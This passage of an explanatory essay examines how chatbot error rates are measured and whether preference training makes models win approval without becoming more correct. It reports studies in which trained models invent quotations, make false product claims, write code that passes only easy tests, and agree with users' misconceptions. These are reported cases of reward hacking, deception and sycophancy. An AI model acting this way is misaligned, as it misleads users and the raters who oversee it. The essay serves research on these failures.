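Two careful experts can disagree about the same answer, and the rule for settling disagreements can make the measured error rate several times higher or lower. In the earlier example of 200 hypothetical answers, 50 contain a substantive error. Suppose that two graders, making their mistakes independently, each notice 70% of those 50 and wrongly object to 10% of the other 150.

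- A single grader objects to 50 answers, or 25%.
- Both graders object to 26 answers, or 13%.
- At least one of them objects to 74 answers, or 37%.

The single grader gets the right total by chance, but 15 of the 50 answers flagged as faulty are sound, and the grader missed 15 faulty ones. Uçar and colleagues relied on one dermatologist, who didn't know which chatbot wrote each answer. In *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots*, which covers 61 questions about bacterial vaginosis, clinicians first scored the answers independently and then agreed on a final score. That is probably the better method, since discussion lets them point out what others missed. But a confident grader may also talk a colleague out of a correct objection.

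Graders who know that a machine wrote an answer may be harsher, as the physicians in Shekar and colleagues' study seem to have been. Only 16 of the 137 studies in Huo and colleagues' review described any blinding, and 18 described training the graders or standardising how they worked.

### One run, one version, one month

A chatbot can answer the same question well one time and badly the next. Asking hundreds of questions once each still gives a fair estimate of the average error rate, because lucky and unlucky answers roughly cancel out, but 20 questions are too few for that. If a chatbot's true error rate were 20%, an audit with 20 questions could easily find anything from 5% to 35%. Huo and colleagues count only three studies that calculated beforehand how large a sample they needed.

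Error rates also depend on how researchers count repeated runs. Suppose a chatbot gets each question wrong in 10% of runs, and researchers ask each question five times. The average error rate is 10%, but the chatbot will get about 41% of the questions wrong at least once. A person who asks once should expect the 10% rate. The 41% rate might matter more to a company deciding whether it can rely on the chatbot never to give a particular kind of bad answer.

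Three of the 137 studies repeated their questions as a check. More recent work does better. Saturn's test, for example, ran each question five times. *Accuracy and Short-Term Consistency of Generative AI Chatbots* tested five chatbots on dental questions on 9, 16 and 23 July 2025. Testing a week apart can reveal changes that companies make to a chatbot as well as ordinary variation between runs, but researchers can't easily tell which of the two they are seeing.

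Those dental results appeared in September 2026, about 14 months after the test. Tiller and colleagues' audit also took about 14 months to appear, and Uçar and colleagues' took about eight. Some of the models were already old when researchers tested them. According to PsyPost, three of the versions that Tiller and colleagues used in February 2025 dated from December 2024, but the ChatGPT version dated from November 2022, so it was more than three years old when the results appeared in April 2026.

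The same chatbot name may refer to different models over time, as *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, a study of advice on vitamin D for children, points out. In April 2025, for instance, OpenAI released an unusually flattering version of GPT-4o and withdrew it a few days later.

A chatbot's settings also affect its error rate. Uçar and colleagues used the free versions with web search off, so their accuracy scores may not match what people get when a chatbot searches the web. In Magesh and colleagues' legal test, all three tools that searched a database made fewer errors than GPT-4 without one, though they still made many. The user's location can also matter. Which? used a British internet address for its 2025 test, and CHOICE found chatbots sending Australians to American services. Only five studies in Huo and colleagues' review recorded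 where the researchers were when they asked their questions.

### What studies leave out, and what CHART asks for

Huo and colleagues' most quoted result is that 99.3% of the 137 studies tested closed models and didn't give enough information to identify them. This figure also depends on a threshold, here the amount of detail the reviewers required. Of the studies that used ChatGPT, 59 said whether it ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and 64 of all the studies gave a date of access or training. By the reviewers' stricter standard, only one study described its version fully. The 99.3% therefore doesn't mean that nearly all researchers hid which chatbot they had used. The reviewers' concern is still reasonable, because nobody can repeat a test of "GPT-4" without knowing which version was tested.

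Many studies also left out more basic information. Only 54 (39%) reported when they asked their questions, 93 (68%) published all their prompts, and 65 (fewer than half) published all the chatbot's answers. I think the missing answers are the greatest loss. A reader who prefers a different threshold can't recalculate the error rate from a percentage alone, but can do so if researchers publish every answer with its grade, much as anyone can work out all four rates from the invented 200.

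The review lists no study that randomised the order of the answers, but in one of the 137 papers it covers, Ayers and colleagues showed evaluators the two replies in random order. Some of its other counts may also be a little low. Its search ended in October 2023, so it covers research from ChatGPT's first year, much of it by clinicians who were new to the technology.

The same group then led work on a reporting guideline called CHART (Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool). Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*, started from 120 possible items drawn from the review. A group of 531 clinicians, researchers, journal editors, patients and others rated the items in two rounds. A panel of 48 then settled on 12 items with 39 parts, several of which match the causes of variation.

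| Cause of variation | What CHART asks researchers to state |
|---|---|
| Questions | Where the prompts came from, who developed them, and the prompts themselves |
| Standard for errors | The reference standard, how answers departed from it, and any check for harmful or misleading answers |
| Graders | How many, who they were, and whether they knew which chatbot they were grading |
| Runs | How the researchers chose the sample size, whether they used separate chats, any check of reproducibility, and every answer |
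| Model and date | Name, version, date of release or last update, and the day and city of the test |

CHART is a guideline for reporting, and Huo and colleagues say it is not a tool for judging study quality. A study could satisfy every item with ten easy questions and one lenient grader, as long as the researchers reported this. The checklist doesn't explicitly require researchers to report whether web search was on, and it doesn't require them to run their questions more than once.

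Even studies that follow CHART can leave gaps. The dental study cites CHART and gives an exact release for DeepSeek (V3-0324), but lists ChatGPT only as "GPT-4o". A company or a well-informed reader could use the test dates to work out which release of GPT-4o was tested.

### Which differences are real

The main audits look less contradictory side by side.

| Audit | Questions | Model and test date | What counted as an error | Out of | Rate |
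|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kabir and colleagues | Stack Overflow, balanced by views, date and type | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), 2023 | Any wrong statement | 517 answers | 52% |
| Yau and colleagues | Ten emergency questions | Four free chatbots, November 2023 | A physician called it dangerous | 20 verdicts per question | 5% to 35% |
| Magesh and colleagues | Legal research, chosen to be hard | Westlaw's research tool, May 2024 | False, or not supported by the cited source | 202 answers | 33% |
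| Andrikyan and colleagues | Ten questions on each of 50 drugs | Bing Copilot, published 2024 | Could cause death or severe harm | 20 answers selected from 500 | 22% |
| Draelos and colleagues | Search-engine suggestions | Four chatbots, late 2024 | Any problem a physician found | 222 answers each | 22% to 43% |
| Draelos and colleagues | The same | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, late 2024 | Unsafe | 222 answers | 5% |
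| Tiller and colleagues | Prompts built to mislead | Five chatbots, February 2025 | Somewhat or highly problematic | 250 answers | 50% |
| Tiller and colleagues | The same | The same | Highly problematic | 250 answers | 20% |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | Scenarios by physicians | ChatGPT Health, January 2026 | Less urgent care than needed | 64 answers on two emergencies | 52% |
| Saturn | Personal finance | 17 models, July 2026 | Any essential point wrong or missing | Over 10,000 answers | 57% |

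The 52% from 2023 measures wrong statements about programming, while the 57% from 2026 measures missing warnings about pensions and debts, so the two figures don't show that chatbots failed to improve in three years. Hardly any two rows differ in only one column, so comparing rows can't separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of the method.

Error rates are much safer to compare within one audit than across audits. In Draelos and colleagues' audit, the same physician graded all four chatbots' answers to a given question, so the gap between the best chatbot, Claude (22%), and the worst, Llama (43%), is probably real. Counting only unsafe answers makes a larger difference, cutting Claude's rate to 5%.

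Tiller and colleagues found smaller differences between chatbots. *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing*, an article on the audit, reports that 58% of Grok's answers were problematic, compared with 52% of ChatGPT's and 50% of Meta AI's. These shares include somewhat problematic answers, which confirms that the 58% BMJ Group gave for "highly problematic" answers was a mistake. The audit found 124 problematic answers in all, so the other two chatbots must have averaged 44%. Each chatbot answered only 50 questions, so differences of this size could be mostly due to chance.

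Studies that vary one thing while keeping the questions the same are the best way to separate real differences from artefacts, but there are still few of them. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues changed only the wording of the prompt and the form of the answer, the share of emergencies that their six models under-triaged ranged from 17% to 50%. *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis* compared the answers of six recent models, including ChatGPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to matched questions about a hip disease in English and Chinese. A model that does worse in one language has a real weakness, provided the graders are equally strict in both.

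Differences between subjects are harder to explain. In Tiller and colleagues' audit, chatbots did better on vaccines and cancer than on nutrition and athletic performance, plausibly because they learn more from well-documented fields. But a different pair of experts graded each field, and the nutrition experts may have been stricter or had less settled evidence to judge by. Having the experts also grade answers by human professionals, as in the study of weight-loss surgery, would help distinguish these explanations. If dietitians' answers did as badly as the chatbots', the high error rate would reflect the subject or the graders more than the chatbots.

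## Do the gaps come from approval-seeking or from limits of ability?

Better grading would give a more accurate count of the approved answers that are wrong, but it wouldn't explain why people approve them. Researchers have three main explanations, which make different predictions.

The model may be unable to answer correctly. If so, its errors should cluster on obscure facts and hard problems, become rarer as models improve, and occur whether or not the user has an opinion.

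Preference training may instead have pushed the model towards answers that win approval. If so, we would expect readers to accept more wrong answers after the training than before it. We would also expect the model to get some questions wrong only when someone hints at a preferred answer.

Alternatively, readers may be unable to spot errors in fluent text, whatever training produced it. If so, we would expect them to miss many errors in answers from models without preference training, and even errors that researchers planted by hand. We would also expect them to do better with more time, better tools or more expertise.

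Lack of knowledge, readers' limits and approval-seeking can all contribute to the gaps at once. Lack of knowledge raises the base error rate, and readers' limits raise the share of wrong answers that readers accept. Approval-seeking raises that share further during training.

### How approval can rise without better answers

Suppose 60 of a chatbot's 100 answers are right, and readers approve 90% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. They approve 74 answers, including 20 wrong ones. The developer then trains the chatbot on readers' ratings. It still gets 60 answers right, but its wrong answers now look better, and readers approve 70% of them.

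| Chatbot | Right answers | Approval of wrong answers | Total approval | Wrong among well-rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 50% | 74% | 27% |
| More persuasive | 60% | 70% | 82% | 34% |
| More knowledgeable | 80% | 50% | 82% | 12% |

The persuasive chatbot gains eight points of approval without giving any more right answers, while the chatbot in the last row gains the same eight points by learning more. A developer who measures only approval can't tell them apart. OpenAI was in roughly this position when users in a trial seemed to like the GPT-4o update that it soon withdrew.

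### Training that raised approval but not correctness

Wen and colleagues ran this comparison on two small models, each with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs for algorithm problems, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

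The researchers trained one version of the passage model with a reward model that imitated people's judgements on the same kind of task, and another with a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgements of programs to build a reward model, so they ran a pilot study to see how people checked code. People typically ran two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark.

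People then judged answers from before and after the training, without knowing which was which. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, judged the answers about passages. They could consult the passage, had three minutes per answer, and earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs and had up to ten minutes for each.

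| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | Wrong among approved, before and after (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements on the same task | 6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% | 37%, 53% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29%, 38% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% | 63%, 74% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three. The last column is a rough calculation from the published approval changes and judging errors that assumes correctness didn't change. It implies that the passage model was wrong 45% of the time in one row and 36% in the other, although both rows start from the same model. The estimates are therefore reliable only for the direction and rough size of the change.

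Someone guessing between two options would accept half of the wrong answers. The passage readers did slightly better than that before the training and clearly worse after it. Readers' limits could explain a rate near 50%, but 65% or 70% suggests that the arguments were leading people to the wrong option. On a question about open-access publishing, the trained model invented quotations full of economic statistics, and a reader cited the statistics as the reason for agreeing.

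The trained programming model also wrote code that was harder to follow, so people relied more on running tests. One of its wrong programs passed every test the reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the reviewer's first test.

When the researchers used the same method to train the models directly on correctness, correctness improved and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. This shows that the models could improve and that the choice of reward made much of the difference.

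The set-up is open to objection because the models were small and a reward for passing two easy tests strongly encourages programs that pass only easy tests. Wen and colleagues reply that this reward agreed with people's judgements almost as well as people agreed with one another (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63). That is a fair defence of using the reward as a stand-in for human raters, but a developer who had the full set of tests would use them.

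It is also unclear whether the passage model could see the passage. The paper lists its training input as only the question and the answer options. If so, the model had little chance to become more correct, and training could improve almost only its persuasiveness. But the researchers also describe the model picking out real fragments of the passage, which seems to require access to it.

The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which most people need about 15 minutes to read. Readers with three minutes had to skim, and more time might have reduced the effect. But the researchers had already dropped evaluators who were careless or agreed blindly with the model, so typical users might do worse.

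### Bad advice from a chatbot that could see the facts

Lack of knowledge can hardly explain the bad shopping advice in Liang and colleagues' experiment. The chatbot always had the full table of product features, while the customer had to ask about them. After training on immediate ratings, a chatbot told a customer that two televisions had the required 8K resolution when none did. The version trained on ratings given after simulated outcomes told the customer that none of them met the requirement.

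A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers during training. It compared pairs of chatbot conversations and chose the one with better service. Training used 10,000 of these comparisons for each kind of advice. As training on immediate ratings went on, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose while the value of their purchases fell, eventually below zero. The same happened with advice on restaurants and online courses.

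The researchers' explanation is that customers base an immediate rating on what they expect to happen, and the chatbot's words shape that expectation. An optimistic false claim therefore gets a good rating. If customers see the outcome before rating, the claim doesn't help, because the outcome depends on the product's actual features.

In the human test, regret was 23% with the chatbot trained on outcomes and 64% with the other, and average utility was 0.43 against −0.16. Higher immediate ratings also went with better purchases for the chatbot trained on outcomes. The other chatbot's ratings had no significant relation to purchase quality (p = 0.47), so the researchers could infer little from a high rating about whether the customer had chosen well.

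In the human test, however, nobody used the chatbot as it was before either kind of training, so the evidence that immediate ratings made it worse comes from simulated customers. A developer's paid raters might also judge differently from Llama-3.1-70B.

The damage may not spread far beyond sales advice. After training on immediate ratings, the model's average score for avoiding made-up content on a general trustworthiness benchmark went from 0.44 to 0.43, too small a change to show that it had become less truthful on other subjects. Training on outcomes raised the score to 0.50.

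### Raters who prefer agreement

A chatbot can also win approval by agreeing with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested for it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The researchers checked that each assistant could say who wrote 15 famous poems, then asked it to analyze each poem but named the wrong poet in the request. The assistants often repeated the wrong name. In another test, the user answered a reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

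To find out whether raters reward such behaviour, the researchers studied 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. They had GPT-4 label the pairs on 23 qualities, then used a statistical model to estimate how much each quality affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors. But no single quality changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

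The researchers then wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. The preference model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the model usually scored the correction higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeable reply higher 45% of the time. Human raters without internet access also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

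The 95% sounds worse than it is, because each agreeable reply was the best of 4,096 attempts and a rater might reasonably mark down a correction that gives no reasons. The 45% may partly reflect a lack of knowledge. The researchers ranked difficulty by the probability Claude 2 gave each misconception of being true, so on the hardest ones the preference model may have chosen the false reply because it had learned the same misconception.

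Preference training had mixed effects on Claude 2's sycophancy. Some forms increased during the final reinforcement learning stage, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. When Sharma and colleagues used the preference model only to pick the best of several replies, two forms decreased. They conclude that human preferences are likely to be part of the cause, and their results don't support a stronger claim.

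### Why models guess

Many wrong answers are about dates or doses that the user has no opinion on. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that such errors begin before preference training. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

A developer first trains a base model to reproduce the patterns in a huge collection of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can't work out a person's birthday if it appears in that text at most once. The researchers prove that a base model that fits its training text well must make errors, even if the text contains none. Its error rate is at least roughly twice the rate at which it would misjudge whether a statement is valid. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should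 expect the base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

A base model could avoid all errors by replying "I don't know" to everything, but then it wouldn't have learned the language. Later training could teach a model to reply "I don't know" only when it is unsure. The researchers argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 20% sure of a date gains 0.2 points on average by guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

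"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is three points. (The paper lists it as two, which doesn't fit the formula.) If a correct answer earns one point, the expected score at 60% confidence is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 for answering and zero for "I don't know". Answering has the higher expected score only when confidence is above the threshold.

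On this account, a chatbot gives a wrong answer because it lacks a fact, and it answers at all partly because of how tests are scored. Neither explanation depends on human raters preferring misleading answers. The claim about base models rests on a proof, but the claim about later training is an argument from incentives, and testing it would require an experiment that trains the same model under both scoring rules. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, also cite evidence that preference training has reduced some errors, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. So training on ratings doesn't always make a model less truthful.

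### Whether errors fall as models improve

If errors come from a lack of knowledge or skill, better models should make fewer of them. This is clearly true for some errors. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, counts letters reliably. In Saturn's test of financial answers, paid models, which tend to be stronger, also passed more often than free ones.

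Greater ability doesn't always mean fewer wrong answers, because newer models may decline fewer questions, as Zhou and colleagues found. Suppose an old model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 30, while its successor gets 65 right, gets 30 wrong and declines five. The successor is more accurate but gives 50% more wrong answers.

The factual error rates that developers report for their new models can mislead in the same way. A lower rate is good evidence of progress only if the developer also reports how many questions the model declined and whether the questions stayed the same. These tests also don't involve readers, so even a fully reported drop can't show whether the remaining errors have become easier or harder to notice.

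### What readers miss anyway

People also miss errors that didn't come from approval-seeking, such as the ones researchers chose for the test of physicians' AI drafts and the bugs contractors inserted for OpenAI's code reviews.

In Wen and colleagues' experiment, people accepted 30% of the wrong programs and 41% to 47% of the wrong passage answers before the approval-based training. Those figures were about two-thirds of the rates after training, so people's difficulty with the tasks accounted for more of the final acceptance rate than the training did.

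The cause is less clear in Shekar and colleagues' study, where lay readers called 87% of GPT-3's low-accuracy medical answers valid. OpenAI offered GPT-3 both as a base model and in versions tuned with human feedback, and the study's preprint introduces the model only as "a large language model". If a base version wrote the answers, preference training can't have caused the result, so the explanation would have to be the model's errors and the readers' limited ability to spot them. If a tuned version wrote them, the training may have made the errors more convincing, but the study has no untuned version for comparison.

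### Base models and their tuned versions

The simplest way to look for an effect of training is to compare the same model before and after it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) does this for 13 versions of models from five open families. Base models largely lacked the habit of dropping a stated answer when the user objects, but every version with later training had it. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of the trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

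Uncertainty can't easily explain that last result, because a model that gave in only when unsure would defend its more confident answers more often. But "later training" covers two stages, since developers usually train a base model on examples of good replies before training it on preferences. If the habit of giving in appears after the first stage, approval ratings can't be its only source, though the example replies may themselves be deferential. Yao and colleagues also found a second kind of sycophancy with a different origin, so a single explanation is unlikely to cover both.

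*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 open models with versions tuned to follow instructions. Tuning significantly worsened calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. For example, a model that gives 80% confidence to a set of answers but gets only 60% of them right has a calibration error of 20 points on those answers.

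This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that base models should be well calibrated and that later training rewards guessing. But instruction tuning again combines several kinds of training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of people's ratings. Moore and colleagues also measured confidence from the model's internal probabilities rather than its wording. Readers never see those probabilities, and a poorly calibrated model may still phrase its answers cautiously. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to much larger commercial chatbots.

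### Corrections that readers may miss

Newer research tests whether models correct users' factual mistakes when they are able to. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) covers seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 2,685 false statements in five languages. In some prompts, the user asked whether the statement was true. In others, a student asked for study resources on it, or a professor asked for academic papers.

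Models generally objected less often to a false statement when it was part of a request than when the user asked them to check it. Asking directly tests their knowledge, so ignorance can't explain the difference. The same may have happened when ChatGPT and Copilot gave advice on investing £25,000 in an ISA, but nobody reported asking them directly about the allowance.

The models raised some form of objection in 65.3% of their replies to requests. In 29.4% of those replies, they mixed an objection with praise or confirmation, usually putting the agreeable part first. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this in 60.1% of its replies. The models objected less to statements that users attributed to a textbook than to those they attributed to a friend.

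This makes it harder to say who is at fault when a user stays misinformed. A professor who reads that an idea is insightful, and two paragraphs later that some researchers consider it an oversimplification, has technically been corrected, but the wording makes the correction easy to miss. In an experiment with 300 people, the researchers found that such ambiguous replies may fail to correct a false belief.

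Approval-seeking is a plausible cause of the wording, but the comparison covers only finished models, so it can't show which stage of training produced the wording. A model may also skip the correction because the user asked for reading material, not a verdict. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the wider research and found that sycophancy is hard to distinguish from related behaviour and that the research doesn't test how people perceive the replies. The 300-person experiment begins to test those perceptions.

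### A test that would separate the explanations

The evidence supports all three explanations, but each kind of study supports a different one.

| Evidence | Best supported conclusion | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training small models on approval | Training can make wrong answers more convincing without making more answers right | Staged tasks, small models |
| Analysis of raters' choices | People sometimes reward agreeable falsehoods, and preference models copy them | The preference for agreement is modest, and truth also wins votes |
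| Theory and factual tests | Models make errors without any approval-seeking | No readers |
| Planted errors | Readers miss many errors whatever their origin | Errors may be harder or easier than natural ones |
| Base and tuned versions | Later training adds deference and worsens calibration | Several kinds of training at once |
| Audits of finished chatbots | Some share of answers is wrong | Silent on the cause |

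Laboratory experiments have therefore shown that approval-seeking can cause the gap, but nobody has measured how much of the gap it causes in commercial chatbots. The two training experiments can't be used to estimate that share, because their designers chose tasks on which raters are easy to mislead.

A better test would compare three versions of one model: one from before preference training, one trained on readers' immediate ratings, and one trained for the same time on checked correctness. All three would answer the same ordinary questions about medicine, law and money. Experts would mark the answers without knowing which version wrote them, and ordinary readers would rate them. Half of the readers would have only the text, and the others would also have time and a search engine. The researchers would also ask each version, in neutral wording, whether the claims in its wrong answers were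 true.

If a model also got the neutral question wrong, it probably lacked the knowledge. If it got that question right but had originally given the wrong answer, and readers accepted more such answers after the model was trained on ratings, approval-seeking would be the better explanation. If readers accepted the same share of wrong answers from all three versions of the model, and fewer when they could look things up, the main problem would be readers' difficulty in spotting errors.

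The test wouldn't have to be very large. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70% in the acceptance of wrong answers, researchers would need about 93 wrong answers from each version. A model that errs 40% of the time would produce that many from about 235 questions, and Wen and colleagues used 250. A chatbot that errs 5% of the time would need nearly 1,900 questions. University researchers could start with the open model families that Yao and colleagues compared. Only the developers can run the test on the chatbots most people use, because no one else has the versions from before preference training.
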